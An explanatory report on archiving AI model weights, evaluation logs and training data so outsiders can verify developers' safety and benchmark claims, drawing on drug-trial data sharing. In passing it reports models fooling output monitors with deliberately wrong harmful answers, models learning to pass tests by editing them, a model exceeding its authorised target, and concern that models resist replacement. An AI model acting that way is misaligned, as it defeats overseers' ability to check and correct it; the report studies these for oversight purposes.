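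Data from Vivli has led to 646 publications, but the platform's totals do not show how many of them checked an earlier result. At least one large project to check earlier results is under way. Naudet registered a plan, *Inferential reproducibility of therapeutic research*, to test the reproducibility of trials from the major platforms, with funding from the French National Research Agency. One of the project's requests, for a Biogen trial, was refused on the grounds that it needed data the trial had not collected.

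That public funding is unusual. About two-thirds of the projects that Navar's team examined had no direct funding. Researchers also have little incentive to spend a year on a re-analysis, because it will most likely confirm the original result and attract few readers, and if it doesn't confirm the result, it will lead to a dispute with colleagues. Some of the investigators whom Naudet and colleagues contacted were happier to share data for pooling with other trials than for re-analysis, and one acknowledged the risk of "naming and shaming".

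### Whether the possibility of checking deters misreporting

Re-analyses might also be rare because archiving works. A company that knows outsiders could recompute its results has a reason to report them honestly, just as the possibility of a tax audit gives people a reason to file honest returns, and outsiders would then find little to correct. But an archive that everybody ignores would also lead to few re-analyses and few scandals, so counting re-analyses can't show whether an archive deters misreporting.

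There is little evidence that archives deter misreporting. The 17 trials that Naudet and colleagues re-analysed are consistent with deterrence, because their authors knew about the sharing requirement when they submitted their work. But the study had no comparison group of trials from journals without such a rule. The surgical trials could not provide a before-and-after comparison, because the new policy did not change how much researchers shared. In the social sciences, results reproduce more often when the journal requires authors to share their data. Deterrence could explain this, but careful researchers may also prefer those journals, and a sharing rule may make them tidy up their files.

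Study 329 is a weak counterexample. The FDA could examine the trial, but a misleading article still appeared. However, the article came out in 2001, more than a decade before GSK opened its data to outside researchers, so the company had little reason to expect that anyone but a regulator would compare the article with the records.

A rough calculation shows how large a penalty would be needed to deter misreporting. If each of the five validation projects in Navar's count covered one trial, about one trial in 650 was checked. Suppose a company could earn an extra $100 million by misreporting a result. If its chance of being caught were one in 650, misreporting would be profitable on average unless the penalty exceeded $65 billion. GSK's settlement was $3 billion, and it covered other conduct too. But critics pick out important drugs and suspicious results, so a misreported trial of a best-selling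 drug might face a one-in-20 chance of being caught. A penalty of just over $2 billion would then be enough.

The threat of volunteers checking a trial is probably real for famous products and negligible for most others. The FDA, by contrast, receives the data for the trials behind an application whether or not anyone is suspicious. A more convincing test of deterrence would compare companies' articles with their protocols before and after they opened their data in 2013 and 2014. If the prospect of outside checks changed their behaviour, unexplained switches of outcome like the one in Study 329 should have become rarer.

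For AI, the effort of checking may matter more than the history of drug trials suggests. Much of the work on Study 329 was reading, and a language model could now make a first pass through 77,000 pages quickly if the archive allowed it. Someone would still need a reason to run the checks. An archive could pay its own staff to re-analyse a random sample of results every year, including dull ones, so that no developer could assume its results would go unchecked.

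## Which AI claims need checking, and what checking them takes

An AI archive would allow more kinds of checks than a drug-trial archive does, because outsiders can repeat the original test on a stored model or run a new one, which they can't do with a trial's patients. The most useful kind of check depends on the claim.

### Four kinds of check

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate (roughly how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%. By late afternoon the page gave 2%, and by the next evening it was back to 4.2%. The listed rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4% and also went back up. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI said most scores vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the software around the model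 and the run.

An outsider with a full archive could check the 4.2% in four ways. *Re-analysis* means recomputing the rate from the evaluation log, either by counting the answers marked false or by marking every answer again. A *re-run* puts the same questions to the same checkpoint under the same settings. *Retraining* means building Astra again from its data and code and testing the copy. A *fresh test* puts new questions about the same thing to the original checkpoint.

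Re-analysis would probably be enough to explain the changes on the launch page, because the logs would show whether the 2% came from different answers or different marking. But it could not reveal that a company had run a test ten times and kept only the best log. Re-running the test could, because the new score would tend to be lower. If the model had seen the questions in training, a re-run would repeat the inflated score, and exposing the inflation would take a test with new questions. Retraining is by far the most expensive check and is mainly useful for claims about what caused a model's behaviour.

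Being able to retest a model also reduces the effect of chance on its score. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models, runs most of them 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Averaging 16 runs cuts this kind of noise to a quarter. Repeating the test doesn't reduce the luck in the choice of questions. If a model gets half of a 100-question test right, that luck gives the score a standard error of 5 points, which would fall to 1.25 points with 1,600 questions. Testers can keep writing questions for a stored model, whereas a drug trial with too few patients stays too small.

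The advantage shrinks when people are part of the experiment. Some tests of biological risk, known as uplift studies, compare volunteers who have a model's help with volunteers who don't. Repeating such a study five years later could use the same model but would need new volunteers, because the original ones will have learned from the first study.

A re-run also needs more than the weights. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), lists the test's inputs and code, the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices), the hardware and software, and the methods testers used to get the model's best performance. The edition of the test matters too, because an exact re-run of a flawed edition reproduces its mistakes. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics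 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

### What each claim needs

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort frontier safety claims into five types. Two are refusal rates presented as evidence of safety, one for harmful prompts and one for attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. The other three are claims that a training method reduced bad outputs, that an outside team found no dangerous capability above a threshold, and that a model's overall risk is low. The table draws on their lists of the artefacts needed to check each type, and adds ordinary benchmark scores and the claim that no test questions were in the training data.

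| Claim | Artefacts needed | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score | Evaluation log, test questions and marking rules; for a re-run, also the checkpoint and settings | Re-analysis, then a re-run |
| "Below the danger threshold" | All of the above, the threshold and the reasons for it, and a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests | A re-run with better settings, and a fresh test |
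| "This training method reduced misbehaviour" | Checkpoints from before and after, logs of both tests, and the data, code and settings for that stage of training | A re-run on both checkpoints, then retraining without the method |
| "No test items were in the training data" | The training data, the test items and the developer's method of searching for them | Re-analysis, by repeating the search; a fresh test as indirect evidence |

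Even a simple score can mislead if outsiders can't see the answers behind it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research by Alexander Panfilov and others in which models answered harmful requests with responses that looked dangerous but were deliberately wrong. These responses fooled every automated monitor that judged the models by their outputs. Re-running the test with the same monitor would give the same misleading total. An expert who read the stored answers could correct it, much as researchers corrected the reported side effects in Study 329.

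"Below the danger threshold" is harder to check, because it is a claim about what a model cannot do, and a badly run test will support it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a harmless example from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages its memory. This harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old history, the same model scored 38.3%.

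A company that made this mistake in a test of weapons knowledge could honestly report a dangerous model as safe. Recomputing the score from the log would only reproduce the wrong result. A careful reader of the log might notice the bad settings, but would need the stored model to find out how much they mattered. The weights are therefore more useful for checking this claim than for checking an ordinary score.

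Claims about training methods need a comparison. OpenAI reported that in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI designed the test after a July 2026 incident in which its models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The strength of the 0% result depends partly on the number of cases. If Astra stayed within bounds in all of 50 cases, its true rate of going beyond the target could still be as high as about 6%. With 1,000 clean cases, that upper limit would be about 0.3%. OpenAI's wording also leaves unclear whether Astra's own safeguards were on.

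Even with all of that settled, Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for anyone to attribute the result to a single change in training. To test a particular method, a researcher would need the checkpoint from just before developers applied it. The researcher could then repeat the next stage of training with and without the method and compare the two models, using the one trained without it as the control. This would cost much less than retraining the whole model, though probably still more than most outsiders could afford.

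FrontierMath shows why the last claim in the table is hard to check from outside. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced a record score for its o3 model, and that only a verbal agreement barred it from training on them. Epoch kept a separate set of problems private. If a model does as well on the private set as on the rest, its score probably doesn't depend on having seen the answers. But checking whether OpenAI kept the agreement would require a search of the training data.

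### Whether the weightiest claims are the least reproducible

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the poor reproducibility of the most serious safety claims an "evidential inversion", because in most of machine learning, researchers face more pressure to let others check a claim when it is more important. An image recognition paper normally comes with its code, weights and a fixed test set, and a general-knowledge score often comes with the questions. But a safety score may be published as a percentage and nothing else. A finding of no dangerous capability may be a few paragraphs without a protocol, and a conclusion about risks to society may have no method that a reader can trace.

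The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, scores developers on how much they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, and the average among flagship developers fell nine points in a year. Six major developers, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, scored zero on information about the model itself. None adequately reported how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

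These scores show that developers disclose little, but not that they disclose less about weightier claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues base that conclusion on their own ranking of kinds of claim, not on a count of published reports. The pattern is still plausible, and part of it has an innocent cause, since a test of weapons knowledge is much riskier to publish than a test of general knowledge.

Their most telling example is Anthropic, which disclosed a lot when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, many of the capability tests relied on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders could not reproduce the safety findings. If this is the best current practice,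 as Vishwarupe and colleagues believe, more reports of the same kind won't let outsiders check such findings.

### When outsiders get a different number

Being unable to check developers' claims matters less if they are nearly always right, as they are on at least one public test. Epoch AI compared reported GPQA Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. Six of the eight reported scores were higher than Epoch's, but the average gap was only 0.7 points, and Epoch's figures had standard errors of 2 to 3 points. The comparison therefore rules out large exaggerations but not small ones. Developers should also expect to be caught if they exaggerate on this test, because outsiders have both the questions and access to the models.

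Larger gaps often come from differences in settings. Epoch AI got 55% for a 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same test, against a reported 65%. It attributed the gap to settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't report their prompt or temperature (how random the model's choice of words is). Epoch later found that common testing programs present even these multiple-choice questions in different ways.

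Scores can differ widely between test setups even when the settings are public. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, publishes both scores. It uses the standard harness to compare companies on equal terms and the other to measure how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge the model.

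ARC Prize's full table also helps explain why OpenAI gave Astra 98.6% in its draft announcement for journalists but 99.99% on the live page, a change that might otherwise look suspicious. ARC Prize got 98.6% with Astra on its "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% on "high", which is a step or two lower. OpenAI says on the page that it reports the best score at any setting, so it probably just replaced the score from one setting with the score from another.

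In the case of o3, the model differed as well as the settings. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch tested the released version in April 2025 and got about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI had tested a pre-release model, and the number of problems in FrontierMath had changed by April. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power on each question. According to Business Ghana, OpenAI's published December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

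o3 also dropped on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of puzzles. The preview had scored 76%, or 88% with almost unlimited computing power, while the released model scored 41% and 53% on its low and medium settings. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what OpenAI said had changed. The released o3 was a different model, with less computing power available and further training for chat. The preview had also learned from 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, whereas OpenAI had not directly trained the released model on it.

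OpenAI's higher scores were real, but it advertised a performance that its customers never got. Outsiders still can't tell how much of the drop came from the change in model and how much from the change in computing power. They could find out by running both checkpoints at both levels of computing power, but they can't do this while only OpenAI holds the preview.

Meta's Llama 4 is a clearer case of misleading reporting. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one, and it did well. LMArena then said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) described the experimental model's answers as consistently longer, more heavily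 formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena tested the version that Meta had released, it came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. But The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Maverick's GPQA score was one of the eight that Epoch found accurate, so one accurate score is weak evidence for the rest of a developer's report.

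A developer can also mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which tests to report. DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, released with public weights in 2026, was about two months behind the best American models by DeepSeek's figures, but eight months behind according to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026). CAISI first re-ran GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's score, which made a mistake in its own set-up unlikely. It then gave the model tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including a private software test that CAISI had built. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but only 44% on the private software test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6.

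CAISI combined its results on a scale where a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. An American agency has an obvious interest in how a Chinese model ranks, but CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the least flattering results afterwards. An archive of DeepSeek's logs for the tests it reported would not have exposed this gap, which could only be found by running new tests on the weights.

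Some of the changes to Astra's launch page are still hard to classify. The page first listed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, then at 78%, then at 83%. That tier has 41 private problems, and the percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. Astra stayed at 97.6%, or 40 correct answers. The drop from 87.8% to 78%, which briefly made Astra look much further ahead, was a difference of four problems. OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from public leaderboards, so it may have switched between published runs.

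Other changes went against OpenAI's interest, including higher scores for two Anthropic models on a medical test. But Forlini notes that AI companies are known to re-run tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy pointed out that this takes little time and helps with marketing. They also found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so an outsider can't do the same arithmetic to tell whether the fall from 4.2% to 2% reflects a change in two answers or 200.

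Better reporting of settings would have prevented much of this confusion, and outsiders exposed the Llama 4 and DeepSeek gaps without an archive. Both points weaken the case for archiving ordinary benchmark scores. But these disputes came to light because outsiders could run the tests or the models themselves. Far fewer outsiders can test whether a model is below a danger threshold, so there is no comparable record of how often such claims are wrong. Those claims most need checking because so little is known about their accuracy, not because developers have been caught misreporting danger as Meta misreported its ranking.

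### Proofs and discoveries

Some AI results can be checked without an archive. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer program has verified every step. Anyone who has a proof checker, such as Lean, and a proof written for it can repeat that verification. They should also read the statement of the theorem to make sure it is the one they care about. They don't need the model's weights, training data or logs, because the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who or what found it.

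Who deserves the credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

The proof would look the same whichever account is true, so only records of the work could settle this. The most useful would be the dated instructions that staff gave the agents, and the agents' transcripts up to the point where the method first appears. The method should be in the instructions if a person suggested it, while the transcripts should include the failed attempts if an agent found it after many tries. A search of the training data could show whether Buckmaster's prompts were in it. But if someone at OpenAI had merely heard that the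 method was promising and decided to devote more computing power to it, any evidence would be in emails or meeting notes, which an archive of weights, training data and evaluation logs would not contain.

Anthropic faces a similar dispute in biology. In September 2026 it announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Biologists with the same databases can look for the system themselves. But according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more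 likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders could check the first claim against the training data and the second against a log of who had opened the stored conversations. Neither claim addresses Mestre's main suspicion, which is about what people told the agents to look for. To check that, outsiders would need the instructions and transcripts from the 21-hour search.

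The Copenhagen team may still have its own copy of what it told Claude. If so, a checker could compare the two sides' records, as a drug inspector compares a company's figures with the clinic's.

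## Archiving model weights

To repeat a developer's test, outsiders need a working copy of the whole system that was tested, not just the weights. The other parts are much smaller than the weights and easier to lose.

### What to keep besides the weights

An archive needs the exact checkpoint behind each published score, which may differ from the one the company released, as it did with OpenAI's o3. A model's name may also come to refer to a different model. Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026 and now redirects requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Someone who reran an old test using the old model name would get answers from the newer model and might not notice.

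The model also needs its tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens, and a template that adds markers showing where each message begins. One wrong marker can noticeably lower a model's test score. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran small open models on several inference engines, the programs that load weights and generate text. One engine, Ollama, put an extra start-of-text marker before every prompt. Removing it raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 8.3 percentage points.

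Ollama also penalised repetition by default. Turning this off raised a small DeepSeek reasoning model's score by 11.7 points. Before any corrections, that model scored 61.9% on Ollama and 78.5% on the reference software, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, also differed between engines, by 8.9 points. So a developer and an outsider could test the same weights and honestly report different jailbreak rates.

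An archive should keep a runnable copy of the engine and everything it depends on, because recording the engine's name is not enough. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment within a single engine that changed only the software for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The generated text changed for 39% to 55% of prompts. Engines also fall out of use. Of the 200 that Pape and colleagues found in January 2026, 44 had gone six months without an update. All 51 managed AI services in their survey were proprietary, so archiving a frontier model would probably mean depositing the developer's own engine, which is another trade secret.

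Sampling settings, such as temperature, are easy to record, but outsiders may no longer be able to use them. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface (API) dated 21 October 2026 rejects temperature and two related settings. Google deprecated the same three in July. Without these settings, outsiders can't repeat a test first run at temperature zero, even on a model that is still in service. The archive would need its own interface that accepts them.

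An agent's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and tools can matter as much as its model weights. The May 2026 version of Google's Antigravity Agent edited a file by rewriting the whole file, and it had to use general-purpose commands to search through files. The September version can replace selected lines and has dedicated search tools, so it might do better on a coding test even if the weights were the same. Google shut down the old version 18 days after releasing the new one.

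The archive also needs to include the safety filters that run outside the model and a record of which ones were on during testing. Without the filters, a re-run could make a well-protected product look dangerous. The record would show whether a tester left them on while measuring what the model knows about weapons, which could hide that the model is dangerous.

The last item is a record of the hardware. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models on two types of GPU (the chips that do most AI computing), in groups of two and four, and with three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The models always chose the most likely next token, with no deliberate randomness. Even so, one small reasoning model's score on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 2024 had a standard deviation of 9 points across the 12 set-ups, or just under three answers.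 On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point.

### Storage is cheap and service is not

A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes. At an illustrative price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing one copy costs $40 a month, or $480 a year. Storing three copies for 25 years, the period for which EU law requires a drug trial's master file to be kept, would cost $36,000. A developer that kept one copy of each of 50 checkpoints from a model's training would pay $24,000 a year, less than the salary of an employee to manage them.

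Keeping a model ready to answer questions costs far more than storing it, because the weights have to be in the memory of running chips. At 80 gigabytes per chip, 2 terabytes of weights would fill 25 chips and leave no memory for computation. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the total is $50 an hour, or $438,000 a year, about 900 times the cost of storage. That pays for one running copy, which could serve only a limited number of users.

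Cost is the main reason companies give for retiring models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, adds that engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems. But when OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, its executive Nick Turley said "It definitely wasn't a cost thing", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). The company wanted to spare users from choosing between models.

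An archive could load a model only when an approved researcher booked a session, rather than keep it running all the time. A day on the same 25 chips would cost $1,200. Mowshowitz expects old models to be cheaper to offer if users accept slower and less convenient access, though he doesn't know by how much. After five years, the engineers' time needed to get an old system working again might well cost more than the chips.

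### Why the same weights can give different answers

Even with a complete archive, a re-run may not reproduce the original answers word for word, because of rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

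These errors are usually harmless, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each later word depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write so much before answering.

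On a commercial service, the order of the additions depends partly on how many other people are using it, because the service processes requests in batches and its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) identifies this as the primary reason that nearly all such services give inconsistent answers at temperature zero. The lab also repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against many engineers' earlier explanation that the inconsistency came from the chips' parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

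The lab then gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

When the lab rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But in a separate test on a smaller model, the better of two versions of the rewritten software slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular engines vLLM and SGLang both use this approach, but one request that needs identical answers can cut the speed of a whole batch by 56%. Such a slowdown would be trivial for an archive with a dozen users, though it is a serious drawback for a company with millions.

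Even after the batch problem is fixed, results can vary because spreading a model over a different number of GPUs also changes the order of the sums. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives identical results on different numbers of GPUs. Yuan and colleagues instead reduced the rounding by storing the weights in 16 bits but doing the calculations in 32, which is slower but much more precise. In their tests, 32-bit precision cut the 9-point standard deviation on the mathematics competition to zero, though small differences remained on other tests. Neither approach guarantees the same answers on future chips.

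These methods also work best if the developer used them in the original test. If the developer used ordinary software, a re-run with the order fixed will give the same answers every time, but they may differ from the ones the developer got.

To check a claim about how often a model misbehaves, a checker should run the test many times with the original settings and compare the rates, rather than try to reproduce identical answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues for judging a model by the range of its outputs instead of a single one. If a model gives dangerous instructions one time in 100 when it chooses words partly at random, a test that always produces the same answer would show the danger every time or, more likely, never.

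### When two scores agree

A re-run should usually aim for statistical agreement, meaning that the new score differs from the old one by no more than chance would explain. Comparing the two runs question by question is a much more sensitive test than comparing their total scores, which is why Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each question.

Suppose a model answered 400 of 500 questions correctly in the original test and 390 in the re-run. If 25 answers went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the drop may be due to chance, because 40 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If 35 had gone from right to wrong and only five the other way, for a re-run score of 370, something about the test would almost certainly have changed.

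The DeepSeek model's answers on Ollama differed from those on the reference software for about 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions, and the model got 219 fewer right on Ollama. If each difference had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, a net loss of more than 40 would have been rare. A checker with both sets of answers would know to look for a fault in the set-up, such as the hidden repetition penalty.

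In these experiments, changing the engine affected the models' scores more than their rankings. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the five models ranked in the same order as on the reference software. The exception involved two models with nearly equal scores. All five models were small, with 4 to 30 billion weights, so the effects could be larger or smaller in a frontier model.

A developer that added one point to its model's score on a 500-question test would probably not be caught if re-running the model were the only check. Recomputing the score from the original evaluation log would reveal the change, provided the log was genuine.

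### What developers promise to keep

Anthropic made the clearest promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this "a small and low-cost first step", which fits the arithmetic above. The Decoder reported that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave, repeats the pledge for deployed models.

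Some of Anthropic's reasons have nothing to do with checking results. The company worries that models might behave badly to avoid replacement, and that retirement might matter to the models' welfare. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismissed the welfare argument as science fiction but fully supported archiving weights. Anthropic also listed the loss of research on past models as a downside of retiring them, and it writes on its deprecation page that "Researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies."

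Outsiders can lose access to a model quickly. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and retired it on 30 November 2026, after 14 months and with 61 days' notice. If outsiders had to wait two years for access, as they do for Bristol Myers Squibb's trial data, the model would have been out of service for ten months before they could begin checking its results.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others through the API on request. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it intends to grant these requests liberally. It chose this model partly because researchers found it interesting and users were fond of it, and it has not committed to doing the same for every model. Opus 3 shows that a company can let outsiders run a retired model, but people checking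 results would often be more interested in a model with a disputed safety result than in a popular one.

OpenAI's public policy on retiring models mostly gives customers time to switch. *Deprecations* sets a minimum notice period of six months for most models and three for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. Customers may in some cases be able to arrange dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, so OpenAI presumably keeps at least some weights for a while. The version of o3 that it released in April 2025 is due to leave the API on 11 December 2026. After that, outsiders studying the gap between o3's announced and released scores will no longer have ordinary access to the only version they could still run.

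OpenAI's best-known statement about keeping weights is a post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised to keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for future historians, as TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* recounts. The promise covers only that model and sets no date. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer who accepted that GPT-4o had to be retired asked whether OpenAI would keep or delete the model's weights.

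Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated" and does not mention what happens to the weights. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, a Dutch programmer asked the company to release the Gemini 2.5 weights under a research and preservation licence when it shut the models down, which he expected in June 2026. Google was still running them in September, but only for people who had actively used them before. This helps existing customers but excludes any outsider who first doubts a result after the cut-off. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's commitments went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

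### Anthropic's promise as an archive

In the terms used for drug trials, Anthropic has promised retention but not deposit or controlled access. Anthropic has the greatest interest in the results, yet it holds the only guaranteed copy, and outsiders have no right to use it. Drug-trial records come with a legal retention period and access for inspectors, but Anthropic's pledge provides for neither. Outsiders would also need a way to confirm that the stored model was the one Anthropic had tested.

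The pledge also covers less than a re-run requires. It applies to weights but doesn't mention the engine, system prompts, tools or filters. It also doesn't clearly cover checkpoints that Anthropic tested but never released or used much in-house. The most worrying fault SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra was in an early variant that OpenAI then replaced, and a similar variant of a Claude model could fall outside the pledge. Extending the pledge to every version behind a published result would take little extra storage.

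A promise that lasts only as long as the company may also end when outsiders most need the weights, for example if Anthropic went bankrupt after an accident that investigators wanted to study. Under the FDA's rules for animal studies, a laboratory that closes must transfer its archive to the study's sponsor. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if they are still too dangerous to release. Anthropic could arrange this now, while it can pay for it.

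Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, objects to the promise for the opposite reason. He imagines people discovering, some time after a model's release, that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights might then be reckless, because someone could steal them or an AI could copy them out. He concludes that Anthropic should not have made the commitment.

This is a good argument against an unconditional promise. But deleting the weights would destroy the best evidence of why the developer's tests had missed the danger, and the developer might want that evidence gone. One of Haggstrom's readers suggested moving such a model to a secure offline facility, where safety researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. An archive could adopt that rule and let someone other than the developer set the date.

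## Archiving training data

Outsiders can use a stored model to see what it does, but they usually need its training data to find out why. Storing that data would be cheap. At about four bytes per token, GPT-6 Astra's 10 trillion tokens of text would fill 40,000 gigabytes and cost $800 a month at $0.02 per gigabyte. A billion images of half a megabyte each would add $10,000 a month. The harder problems are that a copy of the files leaves out much of what happened in training, and that the law may bar the developer from keeping some of the files.

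### More than a set of files

A developer that trains on web pages first extracts the text, removes duplicates and filters out pages it doesn't want, such as spam or instructions for making weapons. A checker needs the filters as well as the remaining text, and ideally the discarded pages. If a developer says it removed dangerous virology papers, a checker could search the remaining text for any the filter missed, but would need the discarded pages to see whether it also removed ordinary medical articles, which might explain a poor score on a medical test.

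Other kinds of training data need their own records. Licensed books and news articles come with contracts that limit their use. Human feedback, meaning people's ratings of a model's answers, makes little sense without the instructions the raters followed. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, so the archive would need that model too. To trace a strange behavior back through text that an earlier model generated, a checker would need the earlier model, the developer's prompts and the rule for choosing which outputs to keep.

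Practice environments are the hardest to archive. A typical one might contain a program with a bug, some tools, and automatic tests that check whether the model has fixed the bug. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass. These attempts are the training data, so the data doesn't exist until training begins. An archive would need the environments, the scoring programs and at least a large sample of the attempts. The attempts could reveal, for instance, that the model had learned to pass by editing the tests.

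A checker who has all the files still needs to know how often the developer used each one in training. Suppose a collection has 9 trillion tokens of web text and 100 billion tokens of mathematics. If the developer uses everything once, mathematics makes up about 1% of training. If the developer uses a third of the web text and repeats the mathematics five times, the share is 14%, and the model will probably be much better at mathematics. Order matters too, because developers often save their best material for the final stage. The archive should record the data used at each step, or keep the code and random seed that fixed the order.

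### Questions that only the data can answer

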